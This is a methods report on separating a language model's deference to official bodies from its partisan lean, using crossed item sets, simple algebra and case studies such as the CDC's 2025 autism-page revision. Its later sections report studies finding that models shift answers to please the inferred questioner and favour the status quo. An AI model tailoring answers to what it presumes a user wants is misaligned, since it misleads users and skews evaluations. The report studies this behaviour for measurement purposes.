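# How to Measure a Language Model's Deference to Institutional Authority Separately from Its Partisan Lean

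## What institutional deference is and why it is mistaken for partisan lean

Large numbers of people ask language models about politics, medicine and public policy, and researchers have tested many of these models for political bias. They usually take a questionnaire written for humans, record whether the model agrees with each statement, and convert the answers into a position between left and right. Most such studies place most models left of center. Institutional deference is a model's tendency to repeat the positions of governments, courts, scientific bodies and established newspapers. When the left happens to agree with those institutions, a deferential model can score left of center even if it has no preference between parties. This report examines whether researchers can measure institutional deference separately from partisan lean.

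A hypothetical partisan model agrees with whatever most supporters of the US Democratic Party believe. A second hypothetical model, the official model, has no party preference. It repeats the published position of the relevant public body, such as the World Health Organization on vaccines or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on global warming, and it does not agree with any statement that no such body endorses. On a test full of statements about vaccine safety and the human causes of warming, both models would give the same answers and get the same left-of-center score.

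The two models respond differently to the statement that the richest one percent control the US government and economy for their own benefit. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2021) put this statement to a national sample in *American Politics in Two Dimensions*, and people on the left agreed more often than people on the right. The partisan model therefore agrees. No central bank, court or statistics office takes this position, so the official model does not agree. A test needs statements like this one to tell the two models apart.

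### Definitions

Institutional deference is a model's tendency to adopt a claim because an official or established body holds it, beyond what the other evidence available to the model supports. A model that says vaccines are safe agrees with the World Health Organization, but it may have drawn that answer from trial results in its training text, in which case it would answer the same way if the organization had never taken a position. To show deference, a researcher has to change the institution's position, keep the rest of the evidence fixed, and check whether the model's answer changes.

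Deference, as defined here, is not necessarily a fault. An agency's statement is often good evidence, and philosophers of expertise have long asked when a layperson should accept such statements. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources models prefer when sources conflict, treats trust in institutions as generally good. It adds that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the institutional view that drowns them out. It also treats a model's source preferences as patterns learned from human writing, without claiming that the model has preferences of its own. This report uses "deference" in the same limited sense.

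A deferential model may repeat an official position, an expert consensus or the mainstream media position. An official position is the stated view of a named public body (an agency, court, ministry or international organization). Expert consensus is the view that most qualified specialists in a field hold. The two usually coincide on settled science, but a ministry can keep a guideline for years after specialists have abandoned it, or drop one after an election even though specialists still support it. The mainstream media position is the account that large, established news organizations share. It is the hardest of the three to identify because nobody publishes it as such, and survey evidence below suggests that attitudes to it overlap heavily with party.

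Partisan lean is a systematic preference for the positions of one political party or side. A claim is party-coded when supporters of one party endorse it much more often than supporters of the other, and left-coded when the party that endorses it more is on the left. Party coding depends only on who endorses a claim, not on whether the claim is true.

### What deference is not

Believing an institution is different from obeying it. Suppose a user pastes into a chat a letter from a tax office that gives the wrong filing deadline and demands a copy of the reader's passport. A model could repeat the deadline as fact and ignore the demand, or question the deadline and help with the passport. The system prompt, the standing text a developer places before every conversation, may specify whose instructions the model should follow, but that doesn't establish whether the deadline is correct. *Authority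 Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) likewise distinguishes training on which instructions take priority from the effect of a named source on a model's acceptance of a fixed claim. The effect of a named source matters most in systems that use retrieval, where software fetches outside documents, for example through a web search, and adds them to the text the model reads before answering.

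Sycophancy is agreement with the user, or with what the model infers the user wants, regardless of merit. It looks like deference whenever the user holds the official view. Kumar and Chopra separated the two by giving models trivia questions with a short note endorsing a wrong answer. One version of the note credited the answer to a "verified source"; in the other, the user claimed to be an expert and to be fairly sure of it. (Words that attribute a claim to a particular person or body are a source cue.) For each version, they calculated the average shift it caused in the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and deleted whatever lay along that direction. In the open-weight model Qwen3.5, deleting the source direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by only 16.8. Deleting the user direction cut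 agreement with the source by only 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6.

If deference and sycophancy were a single habit, either deletion should have weakened both about equally. GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 showed the same pattern as Qwen3.5. The OLMo-2 result was ambiguous because removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced agreement with the source about as much as removing the source direction did, and Kumar and Chopra left that model out of their causal claim. The experiment separates sources from users, but its source was an anonymous "verified source", so whether named institutions such as a health ministry affect a model in the same way needs its own test.

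People also confuse two political attitudes with deference. One is a preference for existing arrangements, which psychologists study as system justification. A model could accept every figure from a national statistics office and still favor replacing the tax system those figures describe. The other is sympathy for authoritarian rule, and survey evidence suggests that people who like authority don't necessarily like institutions. *Liberal-conservative asymmetries in anti-democratic tendencies are partly explained by psychological differences* reports that, in a nationally representative US sample, people who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism were more approving of the insurrectionists who attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Political system justification had no significant effect. Brigevich and Wagner, in *Anti-establishment versus authoritarian populists and support for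 the strong(wo)man*, likewise describe leaders who rise on discontent with the establishment and then weaken the institutions that let them in. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models prompted in English tended to prefer democratic leaders to authoritarian ones, but that finding doesn't show how readily the same models accept an agency's claims.

### The two dimensions in people

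Uscinski and colleagues argue that trust in institutions and party preference vary almost independently in humans. That would be a reason to look for two separate dimensions in systems trained on human writing. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in July and August 2019 and another 2,023 in March 2020. They measured left-right identity with four questions about party, ideology, and warmth toward each of the two parties, and what they call anti-establishment orientation with eight statements. Four of the statements concerned conspiracies (for instance, that plots hatched in secret places control much of our lives), three were populist, and one described politics as a battle between good and evil.

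They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying dimensions that can account for the correlations among many answers. Two dimensions fitted best. The left-right questions had loadings (correlations with a dimension) of at least 0.72 in absolute value on one dimension and at most 0.03 on the other. When the analysis allowed the two dimensions to correlate, their correlation was only 0.066. The 2020 survey and a third survey of 2,015 people that October showed the same structure. Higher scores on the anti-establishment dimension also predicted more warmth toward both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, who stand on opposite sides, a pattern that party could not predict. Between the lowest and highest scores, predicted warmth on a 100-point scale rose from 35 to 50 for Trump and from 44 to 55 for Sanders. There was no significant relationship for Joe Biden.

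Low scores on the scale could indicate deference, because Uscinski and colleagues suggest that people with low scores "may uncritically accept official information". They did not test this conjecture, and a person can reject claims of secret plots without believing every press release. The statements are also all anti-establishment, so anyone who tends to disagree with statements in general would look friendly to the establishment.

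The eight statements differ in how strongly they relate to anti-establishment views and to left-right position. "Official government accounts of events cannot be trusted" is close to the reverse of deference, and it loaded at 0.50 on the anti-establishment dimension and 0.04 on left-right. The two statements that disparage expertise loaded less on the anti-establishment dimension, at 0.38 each, and leaned further right, at 0.17 and 0.25. Attitudes to the news media were even more mixed. In a regression, the belief that mainstream news is deliberately slanted had a coefficient of 0.58 for anti-establishment orientation and 0.49 for being on the right. The near-zero correlation is for the whole scale, which mostly measures suspicion of hidden power, so it doesn't establish how trust in experts or newspapers relates to partisanship.

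Recent polling strengthens that worry. In an Economist/YouGov poll from the last week of December 2025, 82% of Americans agreed that elites are out of touch, and many anti-establishment views had wide support in both parties. But the parties split on questions about institutions and expertise. Among Democrats, 78% agreed that complex problems need professional, organized government institutions, compared with 47% of Republicans. When asked what should guide government decisions, 55% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans put common sense above expert analysis. These are single questions without a factor analysis behind them, but they are more relevant to institutional deference than questions about secret plots are, and the answers differ considerably by party.

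The 2021 study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. All its data are American, and its surveys cannot show that individuals keep the same orientation over long periods. It also expects that politicians can pull anti-establishment voters toward one party, which would make the two dimensions more correlated. A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Left–right political orientations are not systematically related to conspiracism* (Enders, Klofstad and colleagues, 2024), pooled 77 samples from 27 countries, with 161,492 people in all. It found no single relationship between conspiracy thinking and left-right position across countries, or even within one country over time. The correlation between the dimensions should therefore be estimated for each place and year.

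Clarke, Eckerle and colleagues (2025) provide independent support in *Extremism at the center*, a study of people who place themselves at the exact midpoint of a left-right scale. In the 2019 Australian Election Study, 32% of the midpoint respondents they classified had a populist profile, with the lowest trust in the political system, and 11% had an "establishment centrist" profile, with the highest. Both groups had the same left-right score. The populist group also had distinctive policy views, to the right on immigration and to the left on inequality, and Clarke and colleagues call their work exploratory. They advise measuring anti-establishment beliefs separately from left-right position. Echelon Insights has begun to do this in the US with *2025 Political Tribes* (2025), and Pedrazzani and Sumbul (2026) study a related set of attitudes in seven European countries in *Not all crises are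 alike*. Newspapers also differ along a comparable establishment axis in the phrases they choose.

### Why a left-right test picks up deference

A little algebra shows how the confusion arises. For each statement on a test, let L be +1 if the left endorses it and −1 if the right does. Let O be +1 if the official position affirms it, −1 if the official position denies it, and 0 if there is none. Suppose a model's inclination to agree is P × L + D × O, where P is the strength of its party preference and D the strength of its deference. A left-right test multiplies each answer by L and takes the average. Since L × L is always 1, the result is

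measured lean = P + c × D

where c is the average of L × O: the share of statements on which the official position sides with the left, minus the share on which it sides with the right. If officials side with the left on eight statements in ten and with the right on the other two, c is 0.6. A model with no party preference and a deference of 1 then scores 0.6, and so does a model with a party preference of 0.6 and no deference at all. Real answers are messier than this, but the remedy carries over. In a crossed item set, which a researcher balances so that the official position matches each side equally often, c is zero and deference drops out of the score.

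On many US test questions c is well above zero, and at least two works from 2025 use this to explain the lean that researchers keep finding. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to score views on an economic and a social axis. They ran it in 14 languages with 11 prompt wordings. Larger models landed further toward the libertarian left. The researchers suggest this may be because news and academic text skews liberal and also reflects an expert consensus that aligns with progressive views on various issues.

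They did not test this, and their results fit it only partly. Of the 62 statements, 29 concern personal values, religion or sex, on which public bodies seldom have a position to repeat. The answers also changed with the language of the question. Questions in English got the most left-libertarian answers, while those in Turkish and Slovenian often got answers nearer the center. Deference to an international scientific consensus would not explain this difference, because the consensus is the same in every language. Differences in local official positions might explain it, as might the politics of whatever Turkish or Slovenian text the models learned from.

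Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes the stronger claim that models trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. He argues that honesty in science and medicine often means following the best evidence or expert consensus, and that people on the far right more often reject that consensus on climate change and vaccines. He cites research in which pushing models to be more truthful increased their left lean. He also argues that training a model to avoid hate speech and exclusion builds in values that the left prizes more, which is ordinary partisan lean and involves no institution. Hagendorff observes that developers do not instruct their models to honor authority or tradition, so any deference would have to come from expertise and evidence rather than reverence for office. However, the honesty argument shows that models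 must lean left only if expert opinion favors the left on every issue, and he discusses no case in which specialists contradict the left.

These works also disagree about when the lean enters. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents (pretraining), and developers then shape it into an assistant, often using human ratings of its answers (post-training). Gurgurov and colleagues point to the pretraining text, as does *The Hidden Bias* (2025), which found every model it tested on the economic left and took the small differences between them as a sign of a shared source. Hagendorff attributes the lean to post-training. Deference could enter in either phase, since the documents include much official prose and human raters may reward answers that match it. Knowing the phase would therefore not show whether a model had picked up a party's views or an agency's.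 To tell these apart, the test needs statements on which the party and the agency disagree.

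## Choosing claims on which the official position and the party line come apart

A crossed item set has three groups of claims: those on which the official position matches what the left tends to believe, those on which it matches what the right tends to believe, and those on which the two parties believe much the same thing. The researcher asks a model about every claim and counts how often it endorses the official position in each group. That rate should be about equal across the groups for a model that follows institutions, but not for one that follows a party.

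### Building the set

For each claim, the researcher records the exact wording of the official position, the body that holds it, and the document and date it comes from. The researcher then measures party coding with a national survey, by subtracting the share of Republicans who endorse the official position from the share of Democrats who do. One workable rule is to count claims with a gap of 15 points or more as party-coded and those with a gap of 5 points or less as uncoded, and to drop the rest. These cutoffs are arbitrary, but fixing them before testing any model prevents the researcher from adjusting them to get a preferred result.

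Researchers can easily find claims about global warming on which the official position is associated with the left. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in August 2021 that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about seven in ten Democrats and two in ten Republicans said human activity contributes a great deal to climate change.

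Official positions that appeal to the right are harder to find. One document from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for the US Congress, probably contains one claim that appeals to each side. In February 2021 CBO estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million. Pew found that spring that nearly nine in ten Democrats favored a $15 minimum and about seven in ten Republicans opposed it, so the poverty estimate should appeal more to the left and the employment estimate more to the right. Both estimates come from the same agency, on the same date, using the same method, so if a model accepts one and rejects the other, its view of CBO can't be the reason. However, Pew asked about the policy, not the estimates, so a researcher would have to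 test both estimates on a sample of voters before classifying either as left- or right-leaning.

Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report, released by the Justice Department in April 2019, contains another right-coded official position. It stated that the investigation did not establish that members of the Trump campaign had conspired or coordinated with the Russian government. In Reuters/Ipsos polling that spring, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to believe that the campaign had worked with Russia. The test claim has to keep Mueller's wording, because "there was no conspiracy" is a stronger claim than the official position that the investigation did not establish one.

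Nuclear power is a weaker candidate because its partisan gap is much narrower than the one on climate. The United Nations committee on the effects of radiation reported in 2021 that it knew of no harm to the health of Fukushima residents directly attributable to radiation from the 2011 accident. Pew's 2024 survey found that about two thirds of Republicans and half of Democrats favored more nuclear plants. If the left-coded claims have gaps of 50 points and the right-coded ones have gaps of 17, a left-leaning model's party preference will raise its endorsements in the left-coded group by more than it lowers them in the right-coded group, and the difference will look like deference. The researcher should therefore match the groups on the size of the gap as well as its direction.

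Genetically modified food belongs in the uncoded group. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no greater health risk from the modified crops on the market than from conventional ones. In a Pew survey that year, about four in ten supporters of each party thought such foods were worse for health.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design. It asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku for yes-or-no answers on five topics with a stable expert consensus (cutting carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination) and fifteen contested policies without one. Every model matched the experts on all the consensus topics, and the answers on the contested policies leaned liberal. A model with both a high regard for experts and a party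 preference could produce these results, but so could a model with only the party preference, because today's American left doesn't clearly reject the consensus on any of the five topics. Free trade might have distinguished the two explanations twenty years ago, when Republicans supported it more than Democrats did, but Democrats now support it more.

In the same study, Fulay and colleagues had the models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans, either by predicting each person's vote or by estimating which outcome would serve that person best. When the estimates put most weight on the long term, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On the contested policies, agreement with GPT-4o's own default answers rose from 63% to 83%, and average support for more immigration across the models rose from 59% to 92%. The change in instructions may have made the models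 rely more on experts, or it may only have increased the influence of their own default answers. Including claims on which the experts side with the right could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

### Computing deference and lean

Let e_L be the share of left-coded claims on which a model endorses the official position, and e_R the same share for right-coded claims. Deference (D) and lean (P) are then

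D = (e_L + e_R) / 2

P = (e_L − e_R) / 2

A party preference raises one of the two rates and lowers the other, so it cancels out of D when the groups are matched. Deference raises both rates, so it cancels out of P. A positive P indicates a lean to the left. A model that answers yes or no at random gets a D of 0.50 and a P of zero, so the baseline for D is 0.50.

Suppose model A endorses 90% of the left-coded official positions and 30% of the right-coded ones, and model B endorses 90% and 80%. The table compares these scores with those the models would get on a lopsided test of 18 left-coded claims and 2 right-coded ones.

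| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| e_L | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| e_R | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Deference, D | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Lean, P | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Share of official positions endorsed on the lopsided test | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Share of left-side answers on the lopsided test | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Model A's lean is six times model B's, but the two models score almost the same on the lopsided test. Model A endorses 18 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.30 = 16.8 of the 20 official positions, or 0.84, and model B endorses 17.8, or 0.89. Counting left-side answers instead doesn't separate them any better. The pooled endorsement rate equals D + c × P, where c is the imbalance from the earlier formula, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Party preference therefore distorts a deference score, just as deference distorts a left-right score.

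Researchers can use the uncoded claims to check these formulas. If party preference simply adds to or subtracts from a general level of deference, model A should endorse about 60% of uncoded official positions, halfway between its other two rates. If it endorses 90% of them, the description "moderately deferential with a left lean" is wrong, because the model nearly always accepts official positions except when they favor the right. Researchers can't detect this from D and P, so they should report all three rates.

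### Why a few right-coded claims are not enough

Computing the two rates separately removes the pooling error, but on the lopsided test e_R rests on only two claims. Statisticians express the cost as a variance inflation factor. If the party coding and the official position correlate at r across the claims, the variance of the estimates of D and P is

1 / (1 − r²)

times what it would be, for the same number of claims, if the correlation were zero. Suppose the researcher words the claims in each group so that the official position affirms half of them and denies the other half. (This also keeps a habit of saying yes from passing for deference, a risk on the Political Compass Test too because of its own imbalance in direction.) The correlation r then equals c. For the lopsided test r is 0.8 and the factor is 2.78, so it would take about 56 claims in the same proportions to match the precision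 of 20 claims split evenly. At a correlation of 0.95 the factor is about 10. At a correlation of 1 there is no estimate at all, because every claim fits both explanations.

### A model that simply knows the answer

Even on a perfectly balanced set of claims, agreement with the official position doesn't show that the institution influenced the model's answers. Suppose a model ignores institutions and judges 95% of claims correctly, and the institutions are also right about 95% of them. The model agrees with the official position when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, that happens 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time, which would give the model a higher D than model B.

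A model's knowledge can also look like a partisan lean. If the official position is right on 95% of the left-coded claims but only 75% of the right-coded ones, the same model gets an e_L of 0.905 and an e_R of 0.725. Its P is then 0.09, a small left lean, even though the model has no party preference. The risk is greatest in the right-coded group, because a researcher who struggles to find enough claims for it may settle for doubtful official positions. D is therefore best understood as the rate at which a model agrees with institutions. To show that a model agrees because of the institution, a researcher has to either vary the source of a claim or include claims on which the institution proved wrong and score the answers against what turned out to be true.

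### Facts, recommendations and rival bodies

Factual claims are a better core for the set than value claims because a researcher can check them later. Value claims do avoid the objection about knowledge, which applies only to claims that have a true answer. If a model endorses a court's view of how to weigh privacy against security, it can't have looked up the correct weighting. But party preference can influence answers most on value claims, and institutions have no obvious expertise in them.

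Many official positions combine fact and value. "Vaccines are safe" is mostly factual, while "every newborn should get the hepatitis B vaccine" also depends on how one weighs a small risk against a cost. Fulay and colleagues worded their consensus topics as policies, so a model could affirm all the climate science and still answer no. Recommendations also change when the facts haven't. KFF's *CDC Vaccine Panel Ends Universal Hepatitis B Recommendation* reports that the federal vaccine committee dropped the universal recommendation for the hepatitis B vaccine. Recommendations and factual claims need separate totals, because a researcher can't tell from a low combined score which kind produced it.

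Official bodies also contradict each other. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has since concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer in humans. They disagree partly because the cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer under some conditions, while the US regulator assesses the risk at realistic exposures. A researcher can drop such claims, or name the bodies in advance and compute a separate D for each. Separate scores are more informative, but they require enough claims on which the bodies disagree. The variance inflation formula still applies, with r² replaced by the share of variation in one coding that all the other codings together predict.

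The claims must also separate official position from expert consensus. CBO's employment estimate is an official position, but Fulay and colleagues note that experts have no clear agreement on the minimum wage. On most scientific questions the two coincide, so a test built from such questions can't distinguish respect for specialists from respect for public office. Distinguishing them requires a case in which a public body and the specialists disagree.

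### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told readers that research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The agency replaced that statement on November 19, 2025, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). In the new text, the CDC called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. Several CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees in the parent health department had made the change without input from the relevant staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*).

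On its revised page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC relies on reviews from 1991 to 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and certain infant vaccines, mainly the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. For the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, the CDC acknowledges that the reviews found no association, with a high strength of evidence, but objects that the evidence is only observational. These are arguments that a link remains possible, and the lack of a study ruling out a link is very weak evidence that one exists. Specialists rejected the change at once. The next day, the American Academy of Family Physicians published the *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), whose signatories wrote that researchers had studied the question for more than 25 years and had all concluded that vaccines are not linked to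 autism.

The November 2025 change shifted the CDC's position without completely reversing it. The CDC went from denying that vaccines cause autism to having no settled view, or from −1 to 0 in the notation of the previous section. It also now plainly denies that studies have ruled out a link. This second claim, "studies have ruled out a link between vaccines and autism", is better for telling models apart. A model that follows the current official position should reject it, while a model that follows the specialists, one that follows the Democratic Party and one that has weighed the studies for itself should all still lean toward accepting it. Before the change, all four would have given similar answers. The case therefore helps distinguish deference to public office from deference to expertise, but it doesn't distinguish deference to expertise from leaning left. A test still needs claims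 on which specialists side with the right to do that.

The party split on this claim is also less clear than the politics suggests. Republicans have been more likely than Democrats to suspect a link between vaccines and autism, so the CDC's new position is probably right-coded. But KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) describes most people as unsure rather than convinced, although 63% of adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism. A survey that forces a yes or no could turn weak hunches into a large party gap. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor whose approval was critical to Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary, wrote that vaccines for childhood diseases "will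 not cause autism". The public may also not treat the CDC as the final authority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that more people would follow the American Medical Association, a professional body, than the CDC on vaccine safety.

Recording the official position also takes care. CDC's revised page kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading stayed because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Software that fetched only the headings would retrieve the opposite of the text below them. CDC revised its statement again in July 2026, but Funk (2026) notes in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the agency still denied that the old claim was evidence-based.

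In August 2026 President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed the shots for a rise in autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) points out that the order does not directly mention autism and that Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link. By then, many pediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC for trusted information, and some were writing their own, according to *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026). State and local health departments are also public bodies, so even "the official position of the US government" is no longer precise enough to label a vaccine claim. The researcher has to name the specific body and save a dated copy of its page.

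No published study appears to compare models' answers before and after the CDC's change. The nearest is *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (2026), in which Siebielec and Raciborski gave four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions in March 2026. Gemini got 98% right and ChatGPT 86%, with Copilot and DeepSeek in between. The models were therefore still giving standard vaccine information four months after the change. But the questions came from a government information website, so a right answer was usually also an official one. The study also did not isolate the disputed claim.

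*Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths. The models rejected all of them, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. All three models came out before November 2025, so their answers could reflect the old official position as easily as the medical evidence.

An earlier audit could serve as a baseline. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put health questions to five chatbots in February 2025, and two experts rated nearly half of the answers problematic (HealthDay, *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics*, 2026). The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Repeating the vaccine questions on newer models would show whether the answers had changed, though any difference could come from the new models rather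 than the change in guidance.

A better comparison would test the same model throughout. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) proposes testing medical models on successive revisions of the same guidance. It warns that a model may persist with outdated training knowledge or defer too much to a flawed document it is given. In the CDC case, the researcher would ask one model the disputed question with no document, with the old page and with the new page. The researcher would also ask the model what the CDC currently says, because a model that has never seen the revision may repeat the old position out of deference, and scoring it against the new position would wrongly count it as independent.

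### Stated trust and adopted claims

Asking the model whom it trusts is a shorter method, but it can miss deference on factual claims. A forced-choice item might read: "Who should have more influence over public decisions, elites or ordinary people?" The researcher counts "elites" as deference. However, a model can choose ordinary people and still repeat the official position on every factual claim in a crossed set. These answers are compatible because the forced-choice item is about who should hold power, while the factual claims are about what is true.

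The item's wording also distorts the answers. "Elites" is an unflattering word that covers billionaires and celebrities as well as statisticians, and most Americans in the YouGov poll described earlier thought elites were out of touch. Replacing it with "experts" makes the item fairer but not neutral, because Republicans in that poll were much more likely than Democrats to put common sense above expert analysis. A model that chose the experts might therefore be showing a party preference. Stated trust can also overstate a model's deference, if the model expresses respect for nonpartisan agencies but then rejects CBO's estimate of lost jobs.

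One exchange in *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of conversations between users of the social network X and the chatbot Grok, illustrates both measures. When a user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, Grok described them as usually mild and cited CDC data. The user then asked whether the CDC was reliable, and Grok replied that the agency had a strong record but was "not flawless", and that its inconsistent messages during the COVID-19 pandemic had reduced trust in it. A questionnaire would score the second reply as lukewarm, although Grok had just relied on the agency for a medical fact. A single exchange can't show how common this is. To find out, a researcher would give many models both the forced-choice items and a crossed set, and check whether the models that express more trust also have a higher D.

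## Ruling out other tendencies that look like deference

A crossed item set removes party preference from a deference score, but other tendencies can still raise or lower the score. A model may tell the questioner what it infers they want to hear, prefer whatever policy is already in place, agree with statements regardless of their content, choose a position between the parties, or decline to answer. A researcher can detect each tendency by changing one feature of the test and checking whether D, the rate of agreement with official positions, also changes.

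### Pleasing the presumed questioner

Most political audits send a model a bare multiple-choice question and treat the answer as the model's own view. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the answer depends on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel for which they had the separate answers of Democrats and Republicans. They then repeated the Compass, the quiz and the 500 panel questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, adding one sentence about the asker. The main experiment produced 30,990 responses.

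With no added sentence, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. The conservative version of the sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," moved every model to the Republican side on most of the 500 panel questions. On the Compass, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47. Every model except GPT-4o, which stopped at −0.50, crossed the midpoint. The conservative version shifted answers right about eight times as far as the progressive version shifted them left, measured by how far the answers moved from one party's distribution toward the other's.

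| Stated asker | Share of the 500 questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' | How often models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer (30 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The last column comes from a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, in which the models had to say which option the asker wanted to hear before giving their own answer. With no stated asker, they named the Democratic option 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of 353 replies mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar, usually because of the multiple-choice format. They conclude that the standard audit prompt implies an asker who wants left-leaning answers, and that part of the measured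 lean is sycophancy toward that asker.

The follow-up also fits a simpler explanation. Students usually assume that the examiner wants the answer they think is correct, and the models may likewise have reported their own answers as the ones the asker wanted. The models also rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). A model has little reason to expect someone that close to the middle to want the Democratic answer three times out of four.

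Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. But a model that starts further left has more room to move right, and with only six models the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that role-play probably contributes to the shift too, since models may read "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The size of the conservative effect is much harder to dispute than its cause, and it is enough to show that a score from a single prompt doesn't describe how a model treats everyone.

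The effect may be much smaller in ordinary use. For CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the 2026 midterms and sent election questions through each person's account. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. The figures are preliminary and aren't directly comparable with the audit, because many of the questions asked for information (where the candidates stand, how tariffs have affected the country) and the users never announced their politics.

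Party cues should have a limited effect on D if the crossed set is well matched. Suppose a model endorses 90% of left-coded official positions and 60% of right-coded ones, and a conservative cue reverses the two rates. Its lean, P, goes from 0.15 to −0.15, while D stays at 0.75. A bigger problem is a model that infers its questioner's attitude to *institutions*. Models assume that survey questions come from researchers and pollsters, and might well expect them to favor official findings. A model that agreed with the questioner for this reason would endorse official positions in every group, and its answers to the crossed set would be counted as deference.

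Törnberg and Schimmel varied the asker's party but not the asker's trust in institutions. Controlling for trust requires two askers with no stated party, one who says they generally trust public agencies and one who says they generally don't. If D falls from 0.75 to 0.45 when the asker is distrustful, a good part of the original score depended on who was asking. Stated distrust might also lead a model to reconsider the agency's reliability, so the sentence stating the asker's trust or distrust should not give a reason for it.

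### Preferring what already exists

An official position is often also the current arrangement. A model that recommends keeping a vaccination schedule may be deferring to the agency that wrote it, or it may be showing status quo bias, a tendency to favor leaving things as they are. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested chatbots for this bias. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the chatbots advised going ahead with a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new.

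These figures come from a set of policy dilemmas that ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes in more detail. In one, a political staffer is considering a new rule that would pause wind turbines while birds migrate, losing 1% of the turbines' emissions savings. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios by crossing four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They ran each scenario at every trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, for a total of 4,800 prompts per model and 28,800 responses from six models. Another AI model sorted the responses into proceed, backtrack or unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

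The odds that a chatbot recommended proceeding were on average 7.5 times higher for existing plans. (The two overall percentages give a ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from comparing similar scenarios with each other.) Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models showed the same pattern.

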